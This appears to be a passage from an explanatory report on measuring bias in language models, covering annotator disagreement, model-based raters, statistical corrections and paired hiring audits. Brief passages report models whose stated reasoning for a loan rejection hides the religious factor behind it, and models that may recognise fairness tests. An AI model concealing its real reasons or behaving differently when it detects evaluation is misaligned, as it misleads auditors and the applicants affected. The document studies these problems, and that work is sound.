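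People's judgements also depend on whether they rate one answer at a time or compare two. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators judged the quality of model responses in both formats. Agreement was moderate in each, with a weighted kappa (which treats near misses as partial agreement) of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the most disputed items differed between the formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preference implied by a person's own ratings matched the preference they stated just 60 per cent of the time.

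Dropping the most disputed items, which made up 10 to 13 per cent of the data, raised the weighted kappa to 0.70 or more. Removing such items makes agreement look better almost by definition, and it may discard the subtle cases that are most useful for training a model.

### Opinions that don't hold still

Annotators also disagree with themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people labelled the same item inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. They list fatigue and the order of items among the possible causes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions people work under can change their judgements, so dataset creators should not treat each annotator's view as fixed.

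Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't express an opinion. In one dataset used to study post-training, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system would be, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Of the paired ratings for requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent differed by more than 30 points.

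The inconsistencies in PluriHarms didn't cancel out over many raters the way random errors tend to. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests.

That is nearly one label in five, but we can't tell from this which set of labels is better. Part of the gap might come from the method, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent when their scores simply have little room to vary. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better model. These results are also for harmful requests, so the figure for bias in career advice could be higher or lower.

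The data offer no easy way to screen annotators in advance. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, and annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Asking each annotator to label a few items twice would be more useful than asking about their background.

### One label or many

Most datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, which is simple to apply and explain, and good at removing random mistakes. If three annotators each label an output correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. A vote also produces a decision, which developers and employers eventually need. Ordinary training on preference pairs requires developers to say which answer is better, and an employer has to use a tool or reject it.

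The calculation fails when people make the same mistake. Suppose a model writes that a woman "may find the technical side demanding", and three of ten annotators object. The majority label is "not biased", just as if nobody had objected. If those three are the only women on the panel, or the only people who have worked as engineers, their view may deserve more weight than three votes. The face experiments give some support for this, since Black participants were more likely to notice a skew that portrayed Black people badly.

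Majority voting can't remove a stereotype that most annotators share. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that a hate-speech classifier, trained on combined labels, made systematic errors associated with common stereotypes about the groups in question. (Those stereotypes could also have come from the text that the classifier's underlying language model had learned from.)

Xu and Jurgens describe several alternatives to counting votes. The oldest, from 1979, estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake and gives more weight to those who seem reliable. This works better when some annotators are careless, but it still assumes that every item has one correct label, so an annotator who regularly notices what others miss may look unreliable.

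Other methods do not make that assumption. A model can learn to predict each annotator's labels separately, or to predict what share of people would object to an output. In "jury learning", developers choose the make-up of a panel, for example half women and half men, and the model predicts how that panel would vote. Developers therefore choose explicitly whose views count, whereas with a majority vote this depends on who signed up for the work. Earlier research reviewed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* found that models which preserve individual perspectives can outperform those trained on majority labels on subjective tasks.

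These methods need more data. Each annotator usually labels only a small part of a dataset, and few datasets record who the annotators were. Adding demographic information sometimes improves predictions very little. A more basic objection, which follows from Ghafouri and colleagues' argument, is that a model can preserve noise as if it were a minority perspective. For example, it might preserve both ratings from someone who rates a greeting at 10 one day and 100 another.

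The right method therefore depends on why people disagree. If the question is whether a chatbot described maternity leave correctly, an expert should look up the law rather than put it to a vote. If annotators understood the instructions differently, the researchers should rewrite them and collect the labels again. If people understand the question and give steady answers but still disagree about whether a phrase is patronising, their differing labels are worth keeping. Lo and colleagues released their annotators' labels unmerged for this reason. Anyone using the dataset can still calculate a majority, without losing the dissenting votes that a single majority label would hide.

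## Can a language model do the labelling?

Collecting several careful human opinions on every output soon becomes expensive, and a developer may need labels for millions of outputs. Many researchers therefore use an automated rater. *FairI Tales* (2025), which tests models for stereotypes about Indian identities, calls human evaluation the gold standard but uses Llama 3.3 for its ratings because people can't work at that scale.

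Labelling with a language model costs far less than hiring people. In a study for OpenAI, Eloundou and colleagues paid people $0.50 per judgement to compare chatbot answers. They collected 40 judgements on each pair, so a pair cost $20 before fees. Their main dataset had 1.1 million prompts, and even one judgement on one pair of answers per prompt would have cost $550,000. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) used three small models to read stories and list facts about the main character. The models did this about 2.2 million times for $2,784.

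Privacy was another reason OpenAI used a model to rate the answers. The 1.1 million prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations, and a model could rate the answers and report totals without anybody reading the chats. The hired workers saw only answers to prompts from two public collections.

### How OpenAI's rater worked

OpenAI published its study in October 2024. GPT-4o rated six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all of which newer models have since replaced. The method is still a useful example because the researchers described its failures in detail.

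The researchers took the first message of each chat and had a model answer it as if the user had a different name. They left out later messages because a user who got a different first answer might have replied differently. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so they only had to add a line such as "My name is Ashley". They sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, which included career advice, cover letters and performance reviews.

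The rater then read the request with two answers, one written for a woman and one for a man, and chose one of three verdicts: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. The researchers did not tell the rater who had received which answer, because when they did so in earlier versions, it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. They also removed users' names from the answers. Cases where the chatbot refused one person's request needed separate treatment, because the rater tended to call them biased even when the chatbot refused both groups equally often.

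Models that compare two texts often favour the text in a particular position, such as the first. The researchers therefore asked about every pair twice, in both orders, and kept the lower of the two probabilities the rater gave to a verdict. If the rater gave "harmful stereotype" a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other, they used 0.2.

The last step was to subtract reverse stereotypes from forward ones. In an invented example of 1,000 pairs of answers to career questions, 30 fit a harmful stereotype and 24 reverse it, so the net rate is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 per cent. Without the subtraction, the model would appear to stereotype people five times as often. The difference of six pairs could be due to chance in a sample this small, but the same rates in 100,000 pairs would give a difference of 600, which is far too large to be due to chance.

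OpenAI's real data were more lopsided than this example, with reversals only about a tenth as common as stereotypes in GPT-4o-mini's answers. For the newer models, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent on a random sample of chats. Story writing produced the highest rates. In a smaller test that used stated characteristics instead of names, users who mentioned a hearing or visual impairment got more biased answers in career advice than in most other tasks.

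### Finding differences nobody specified

The rater could count harmful stereotypes only if it recognised them in a single pair. To find subtler patterns, the researchers used a four-step procedure:

1. The rater reads seven prompts at a time, each with two answers, and suggests differences that occur more than once, in at most six words each. It doesn't know that the answers were for different groups. The researchers repeat this with many random batches.
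2. The rater turns the suggestions into questions, such as "Which response uses simpler language?", and merges those that mean the same thing.
3. The rater labels every pair of answers for each question, again in both orders.
4. A statistical test keeps only the differences that are unlikely to be chance. The threshold gets stricter as the number of questions grows, because with 100 questions a few would pass an ordinary test by luck.

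The researchers could then have the remaining differences rated for harm. They ran the procedure on about 20,000 career-advice prompts. The rater judged GPT-4o-mini's answer to the woman more personable in 52.1 per cent of pairs and its answer to the man more detailed in 51.7 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

People might not recognise these differences. When workers judged which of two answers used simpler language, their average verdicts had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rater's. The researchers therefore present these results as a proof of concept. A consistent difference in the rater's labels shows that something in the answers varied with the name, but the short description may not capture it accurately.

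### Did people agree with the rater?

For harmful stereotypes, Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the average judgement of 40 people per pair. Half the people came from each of the two groups in question. There were about 50 pairs for each comparison, though only 43 for the Hispanic-White one. The researchers also tried raters from Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude families on the same pairs. These are some of the correlations with people's average ratings:

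| Comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o did well on gender but poorly on the Hispanic-White comparison, where it agreed with people on the direction of the stereotype in only 42 per cent of pairs. The researchers conclude that raters from other model families did not agree with people substantially more than GPT-4o did. That is fair for three of the four rows, but the largest Llama model did much better on the fourth. Several smaller or older raters did badly, and Claude 3 Opus had a correlation of zero on that row.

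These samples are too small for fine distinctions. With 43 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. The researchers also picked pairs from across the whole range of GPT-4o's ratings, including extreme cases that are very rare in ordinary chats, because a random sample of 1,000 pairs might have contained one harmful stereotype or none. But a wide range of cases tends to raise a correlation, so agreement on everyday answers could be lower.

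When GPT-4o and people disagree, it can be hard to say who is right. In one case, a user asked for a 450-character bio of somebody who loves books. The bio for Kimberly called her "a cherished friend to fellow book lovers", and the one for James mentioned "his lifelong quest for knowledge". On a scale from −1 (a reverse stereotype) to 1 (a harmful stereotype), GPT-4o rated this pair 0.94 and people rated it 0.10 on average.

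The rater may have overreacted to the words "her" and "his", which revealed who each bio was for. The researchers had reduced false alarms by hiding that information. But earlier studies found the same contrast between a warm woman and an intellectual man in model-written reference letters, so most of the workers may have missed it. Either way, the disagreement counts as the rater's error, because the correlation uses people's average rating as the truth.

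### Newer models and a wider range of stereotypes

OpenAI's human check covered only gender and race, and the models used as raters are old. Le Jeune and colleagues tested many more characteristics on 23 models that were current in early 2026. The models wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as gender or religion, and a situation, such as an argument with a coworker. Three small models then extracted the character's other characteristics, and statistical tests identified combinations of characteristics that occurred at least twice as often as expected.

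This produced 1,580 associations. Some are harmless, such as older characters being retired. Others concern work. Characters in administrative support were disproportionately women in all ten languages, and 12 of the 23 models tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance.

The extraction was an automated labelling task, and the researchers checked it by hand on 30 stories. The models contradicted the human label for 4.8 per cent of characteristics overall, but for 13.3 per cent of characters' professional fields. The second figure is a rough estimate because it represents only four stories, but jobs seem to have been one of the harder things to extract.

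The researchers then asked 247 people in the UK to rate, on a five-point scale, whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and put the same question to all 23 models. About eight people rated each association. The models' average rating correlated at 0.64 with the average human rating. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.46 (Grok 4) to 0.59, so averaging across models helped a little. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because people here judged a bare statement about a pattern rather than two pieces of text.

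Models rated harm lower than people did for stereotypes involving these characteristics:

- age and marital status
- education, employment status and income
- religion and political orientation
- immigration status, and living in a city or the countryside

They rated it higher for gender and for whether somebody is transgender, subjects that fairness research and safety training have concentrated on. Some companies' models were harsher overall than others, but after the researchers adjusted for that, the pattern was similar for American, European and Chinese models.

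This matters for hiring because education, employment status and income were also among the characteristics with the most harmful associations in the stories. A model checking its own stories would tend to be too lenient where they most needed checking. An employer's rater might likewise flag "she is warm and supportive" but miss a remark that an unemployed applicant probably lacks drive.

The gaps are small, though, at 0.13 to 0.31 of a point for the underrated characteristics. The human panel was also 89.9 per cent White and entirely British. The researchers wanted a uniform panel to reduce disagreement, and they acknowledge that other people might produce a different list. The models may rate religion too low, or this panel may have rated it unusually high.

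### Whose judgement does the rater match?

If a panel's make-up can change the results, a language model used as a rater might reproduce the views of one group. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They compared three models' labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with those of individual annotators whose gender, race and education they knew.

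The best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much the annotators disagreed with each other about the text. Demographics mattered much less. The models' estimated probability of agreeing with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, and the group they agreed with more varied by dataset. For example, models agreed more with White annotators on politeness but less on one of the toxicity datasets.

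This result is partly arithmetic, because if ten people split evenly over whether a comment is toxic, any yes-or-no label will match exactly five of them. The researchers also combined all non-White annotators into one group, which could hide differences between Black and Asian annotators, for example. Still, the finding gives little support to the fear that automated raters consistently favour the majority group's judgments.

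It doesn't contradict *StereoTales*, which examined who the stereotype is about, whereas Brown and colleagues examined who the annotator is. A model could agree equally well with men and women and still underrate stereotypes about old people. None of the texts in the 2025 study were hiring decisions or career advice, either. (Raters can also react to the dialect of a text, which a later section covers.)

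Some researchers have tried to get a wider range of views by telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman aged 23 to 45 with a bachelor's degree. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tweets that people had labelled as sexist or not. Giving the model an identity often failed to improve its agreement with the human labels and sometimes reduced it. Annotators' demographics explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in the human labels, and the content of the tweets explained much more, so the invented identities could add little.

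### Rating one's own family

OpenAI used one of its own models to rate OpenAI models for bias, with the same rater before and after reinforcement learning. *Play Favorites* (2025) found good evidence that GPT and Claude raters, when scoring quality, tended to favour answers from their own model families even after allowing for differences in quality, while Llama and Mistral raters did not.

Favouritism can also arise through training data. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), one model wrote training material for a second model, and a rater judged the second model's answers. The researchers' measure of favouritism averaged 23.6 per cent when the rater had written the material, 8.9 per cent when a different model from the rater's series had written it, and 2.8 per cent when the writer came from another series.

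This kind of favouritism is less of a problem for OpenAI's design because both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a preference for that model would not favour the woman's answer or the man's. The greater danger is that the rater shares the model's blind spots. If a model has learned to treat a stereotype as ordinary, it may both write it and fail to flag it. A rater from another company would help only if it had different blind spots, and *StereoTales* suggests that many are common to the whole industry.

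### What human checking can repair

The usual safeguard is to have people label a sample and compare their labels with the model's. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a study of gender bias, four annotators and two models labelled 100 model-written narratives. The models matched the majority human label about 82 to 86 per cent of the time on which character had higher status, but only about 69 per cent of the time on who the main character was. Agreement on one question is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another, even for the same texts.

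Researchers sometimes also run the rater twice to check its consistency. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini gave 94 per cent of responses the same stereotype label on a second run as on the first. Two of the researchers also labelled 150 responses themselves. This was the more important test, because a rater can give consistent labels while missing the same stereotype every time.

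A human sample can also correct the rater's totals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest formula, in which a label is 1 for "stereotyped" and 0 for "not stereotyped":

corrected rate = rater's rate − average of (rater's label − human label)

Suppose a language-model rater flags 12 per cent of 10,000 pieces of career advice. People and the rater then both label another 200 pieces, chosen at random. The rater flags 26 (13 per cent) and people flag 16 (8 per cent), so the rater's rate is 5 percentage points too high. The corrected rate for the 10,000 pieces is therefore 12 − 5 = 7 per cent.

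The precision of the estimate depends on how many items the rater wrongly flags and how many it misses. If it wrongly flagged 14 of the 200 and missed 4, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would give about the same margin, so the 10,000 automated labels would add no precision. If the rater wrongly flagged 10 and missed none, the margin would fall to about 3 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a sufficiently accurate rater can give more precise results than human labels alone.

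Real raters don't always meet that standard. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared models' ratings of AI responses to occupational tasks with workers' own ratings. Using human labels to correct the models' ratings almost eliminated their average error, but giving every response the same score worked about as well. The models' ratings could have narrowed the uncertainty by at most 4.3 per cent. Very small human samples also cause problems, and the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports results only when it has at least 15 human labels.

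To measure bias, the sample also has to cover each group. If a rater raises more false alarms about advice to women than about advice to men, subtracting the same overall error from both rates leaves the false gap between them. The correction also can't recover a stereotype that the human labellers missed.

Correcting a total doesn't fix the individual labels. In the invented example, the developer knows that the rater flags too much but not which of its 1,200 flags are wrong. The corrected total is good enough for reporting how often a model stereotypes people, but it is much less useful for post-training, which depends on the individual labels.

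## How do paired tests find bias that single outputs hide?

If a hiring tool recommends 50 per cent of men and 48 per cent of equally qualified women, every rejection can look ordinary, because the two-point gap appears only in the totals.

Even comparing two answers may not reveal bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one and rejected the other. The written reasoning for the rejection treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval treated the same debts as outweighed by good credit. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, and either would look sensible on its own. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage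 points more often.

A single pair can also suggest a bias that isn't there. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, put different Indian surnames on the same CVs. One model scored "Pooja Nadar", whose surname suggests a legally protected caste or tribe, at 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78. Another model scored "Sneha Yadav", also from the protected category, at 78 and "Sneha Jha" at 55. Across the whole experiment, the researchers found no significant difference in scores between the two kinds of surname.

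A paired test deals with both problems by giving a model many pairs of inputs that differ only in a group signal and counting how often each version does better.

### From employers to language models

Social scientists have used paired tests on human decision-makers for at least fifty years. The best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Most ads got four CVs, two with names like Emily Walsh and two with names like Lakisha Washington. CVs with White-sounding names got a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 per cent.

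The four CVs were different, since an employer would notice duplicates, so any one employer could have defended its choice. The researchers assigned the names to the CVs at random. For 88 per cent of the ads, the two groups did equally well, usually because nobody got a call. But 111 employers favoured the White names and only 46 favoured the Black names, a split far too uneven to be luck.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita and colleagues, or by 1.6 points within the same employer and occupation.

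In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to 14 language models. A model can't detect a duplicate when it receives each CV in a separate request, so the two CVs can be identical apart from the name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, far more than anyone could send to real employers on a similar budget.

### Setting up the pairs

The researcher first needs a set of profiles. Gao and colleagues invented candidates with schools and former employers from the area of each job, while Gaebler and colleagues started from real applications. A language model can also write the profiles. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a system that writes a neutral candidate first and then adds the group signals. The paper warns that the model may add its own stereotypes at the second stage, and recommends that people review a sample. Keita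 and colleagues ran an automatic check that the versions of each CV differed only in the intended signals.

To choose names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates for ones that were much more common in one racial group, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not take them to be Black names, even though they were statistically distinctive.

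Researchers can ask a model to identify the race and gender that each version is meant to signal. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, the models usually identified both correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. In Keita and colleagues' study, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White version only 8 per cent of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. An apparent gap between Black and White candidates in that study may therefore partly reflect whether the models could identify a candidate's ethnicity at all.

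The prompt has to stay the same throughout the test. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was a hiring manager, showed it the job and one candidate, and asked whether to arrange a phone screen, with a one-word answer of "yes" or "no". They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, so Roy and colleagues had each model evaluate each CV 20 times. The researcher discards any pair with an unusable answer and counts the rest.

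### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Second group: yes | Second group: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group: yes | 480 | 60 | 540 |
| First group: no | 30 | 430 | 460 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

The model says yes to 54 per cent of the first group and 51 per cent of the second, a gap of 3 percentage points. In 910 pairs both candidates got the same answer, so these pairs give no information about which group the model favours. That leaves 90. If the model favoured neither group, they should split roughly 45 to 45, as coin tosses would. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

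statistic = (|60 − 30| − 1)² / (60 + 30) = 841 / 90 ≈ 9.3

The "− 1" is a continuity correction, a small adjustment made because counts are whole numbers while the threshold comes from a smooth curve. If there were no bias in either direction, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5 per cent of tests, the usual standard for significance, and would reach 9.3 in about 0.2 per cent.

The same 3-point gap can be much weaker evidence of bias towards one group. If 300 pairs favoured only the first group and 270 only the second, the statistic would be 841 / 570, or about 1.5. The model would have no clear direction of bias, but changing the name would change its decision in 57 per cent of pairs, which is also alarming. A report should therefore give both counts as well as the gap.

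Matching also greatly reduces the sample a test needs. A researcher would need about 9,800 unrelated applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between 50 and 48 per cent, but only about 1,200 matched pairs if the name changed the answer in 6 per cent of them. That rate is realistic. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443, which is 5.8 per cent of pairs in total.

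### Shared CVs and repeated tests

McNemar's test treats every pair as independent evidence. Suppose the 1,000 invented pairs came from only ten job ads, with 100 pairs each. If one oddly worded ad produced most of the 60 cases, the result would be poor evidence about the other nine. Statisticians call a group of related observations, such as the pairs from one ad, a cluster.

Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each of 6,006 ads. They averaged the differences within each ad and analysed the averages. They also resampled the ads 2,000 times, keeping each ad's four pairs together, to see how much the gap varied. Neither method changed their main conclusions, but clustering can matter a lot when a study reuses a dozen CVs hundreds of times.

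Running many tests causes false alarms too. If 14 unbiased models each took an independent test at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one looked biased would be about 51 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. Two of the race gaps that Gao and colleagues measured were no longer significant after this correction. The invented result above, with a probability of about 0.002, would be significant among 14 tests but not among 36.

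The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false alarm, so it can easily miss small, real biases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with twice that figure, and so on. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as significant. Keita and colleagues used this procedure because they ran 555 salary tests for each of two recruiter roles, and about 28 tests per role would look significant by luck if there were no real differences.

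### What else changes with the name

A significant result shows that the name mattered, but not why. Names also signal education, income and citizenship, and they can suggest age because they go in and out of fashion. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers might be reacting to class. They compared callbacks for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship. This finding may not hold for language models.

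Other signals have similar problems. "Mrs" indicates that a woman is or has been married, while "Ms" does not, though in Keita and colleagues' study the choice between them significantly affected the salary gap in only one of five models. Added text can also matter because it makes a CV fuller. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared the same CVs with and without an "additional information" section. CVs whose extra section had no ethnic signal did better against the shorter CVs than those whose section had one. The extra sections should all have been equally irrelevant to the job, but it's hard to separate a reaction to ethnicity from a reaction to the rest of the content.

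A paired test also can't detect unequal outcomes caused by a neutral rule, such as the earlier one that rejects everyone with a career gap.

### The form of the question

A yes-or-no answer can hide a difference in how a model rates two CVs. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, and one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When asked for a yes or no instead, the model shortlisted both versions every time. A yes-or-no answer could also hide a bias that moved scores by a few points. Most of the nine models that Chen and Xiao tested shortlisted everybody, which left no differences to measure.

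Side-by-side comparisons avoid this, but as with automated raters, the order of the options affects the choice. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs, most chose the first far more often. The four models Roy and colleagues tested tended to choose the second, and two of them chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. Researchers can show each pair in both orders and also swap the genders within it, as in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, so that neither CV always belongs to the man.

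Forbidding ties can greatly change the result of a paired test. With a forced choice, Chen and Xiao found a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against the Anglo candidate, far below the usual warning line of 0.8. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 per cent of pairs equal and the gap disappeared. They consider the 0.39 spurious, which is probably right for an employer who scores candidates separately. But an employer with one interview slot and two equal candidates has to choose, and a slight lean that a model would otherwise report as a tie could decide who gets the interview.

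The wording around the question may matter as well. Keita and colleagues gave models the full CV but asked for a salary "based on the name only", and the gender gap grew in eight of ten combinations of model and recruiter role. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the language of the job ad can trigger bias even when the candidates stay the same. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added real company names and descriptions of company culture to simple hiring prompts. According to Keita and colleagues, instructions against bias that had worked with the simple prompts then failed. The pattern Gaebler and colleagues found, however, stayed much the same when they reworded their prompt and moved the job from a diverse Texas school district to a mostly White one in West Virginia.

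### Does the format decide the result?

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) suggested that choices in test design explain why studies of the same models disagree. The study had 14 models judge requests for financial help. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than White claimants and showed no clear effect for Black claimants.

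The models also divided $10,000 among claimants. When the requests were identical except for names, nearly all the models split the money equally. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 when the claimants also had different stories, which disguised the test. The models may have split the money equally in the first version because they recognised the test. But equal shares are also the right answer to identical requests, as Lukk acknowledges. Some of the rise may also be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of the gaps regardless of direction, so chance gaps could not cancel out.

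*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The study used 12 profiles in each field and put 40 names on each, five for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, handled 40,726 requests in all. The models rated profiles one at a time from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four, with ties allowed.

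The ranking test had four versions:

- the same profile under names from four racial groups
- the same profile under names from one group, with a different hobby or neighbourhood each time
- four profiles of different quality, with names from four racial groups
- four profiles of different quality, with names from one group, as a placebo

In the third version, each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. This let the researchers separate the effect of race from the effect of quality without making the purpose of any single request obvious.

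The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender was significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 of a point higher than White applicants, about half Lukk's figure, and the yes-or-no gap of 0.2 percentage points was indistinguishable from zero.

After adding more hiring rankings, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 of a place, which is smaller than the 0.067 that Lukk found for Asian claimants. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or medicine.

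The form of the test affected the rankings. Being listed first improved the rank by 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ranks vary). The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Position therefore appears to matter about twice as much, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that it matters more at all. The study's conclusion that verdicts reflect the audit's construction "more than demographic bias" goes slightly further than this result supports.

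The models tied all four applicants in every group that shared one profile, whether the names suggested different races or the applicants had different hobbies. When asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described 89 per cent of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2 per cent of the disguised rankings. In a multiple-choice version, the figure for the disguised rankings was 70 per cent, but it was also 74 per cent for the placebo, which contained no racial comparison. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option apparently suggested the answer. The experiment can't show whether the models tied the candidates because they recognised a test or because the candidates were identical.

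A mistake in the study shows why each group needs the same CVs. Black applicants seemed to receive lower ratings under two reworded prompts, by 0.32 of a point in one analysis. But the researchers had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker CVs in this part of the study. When they compared ratings for the same CVs, the effect shrank to 0.01. Paired tests are meant to prevent this kind of mismatch, and the researchers found it only because they checked which CVs each group had received.

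The study is good evidence that Lukk's result doesn't automatically carry over to hiring, but it has only 12 profiles per field. It also signals race by name alone and allows ties, so it doesn't rule out bias when rankings are forced or race is signalled in other ways.

### Can the test detect bias at all?

A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. If the 90 differing pairs in the invented example had split 48 to 42, the gap would be 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. That result isn't significant, but it is compatible with a real gap of 2 points.

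*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models published in July, points out that researchers rarely confirm that their test can detect bias. It included a positive control, a comparison in which a working test should find a difference, and the models did respond to real differences in candidates' quality. The audit then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt and adding the kind of "culture fit" language that employers use. Bias by race and gender stayed very small, although the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

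The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced. Most of this preference, which could have looked like age bias, came from how the CVs were put together. A modest effect remained when the prompt was casual.

This control shows that a model has read the CV if it notices a missing qualification, but the test might still miss a one-point gap by race. A more direct check is to plant a bias of known size and try to find it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their medical rankings and recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, and those are closer to the sizes in dispute. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to be biased without mentioning it, and their method caught 34 of 40 such cases.

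### What a credible test should contain

A company or researcher testing a hiring tool should include:

- **The real task.** Use the model version, prompt, job ads and form of answer that the employer uses. If the employer ranks candidates, a yes-or-no test is not enough.
- **A plan made in advance.** Name the main comparison and the smallest gap that would matter, then collect enough pairs. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 4,700 pairs if 6 per cent of them differed.
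- **Several signals.** Use many names per group and at least one other kind of signal, and check what the model infers from them.
- **Comparisons that should show nothing.** Repeat identical requests, and compare names from the same group, to see how large a gap chance can produce.
- **Balanced order and composition.** Put every candidate in every position, record ties, and confirm that each group received the same CVs, including in any smaller follow-up test.
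- **A planted bias.** Make it about as small as the gap that would matter.
- **A check on quality.** *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that many models don't consistently choose the better-qualified candidate. A tool that chose at random would pass a bias test and still be useless.
- **Full results.** Publish the number of pairs that favoured each group, the gap with its margin of error, how the analysis handled repeated CVs, and every comparison made, including those that found nothing.

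## How is bias flagged in tools that screen real applicants?

An employer that already uses a screening tool can also count how many real applicants from each group got through, without the altered copies of applications that a paired test needs. US investigators used this method on written tests and education requirements decades before anyone hired with AI.

### The four-fifths rule

US guidelines commonly treat an impact ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate. With more than two groups, the auditor compares each group's rate with the rate of the most selected group.

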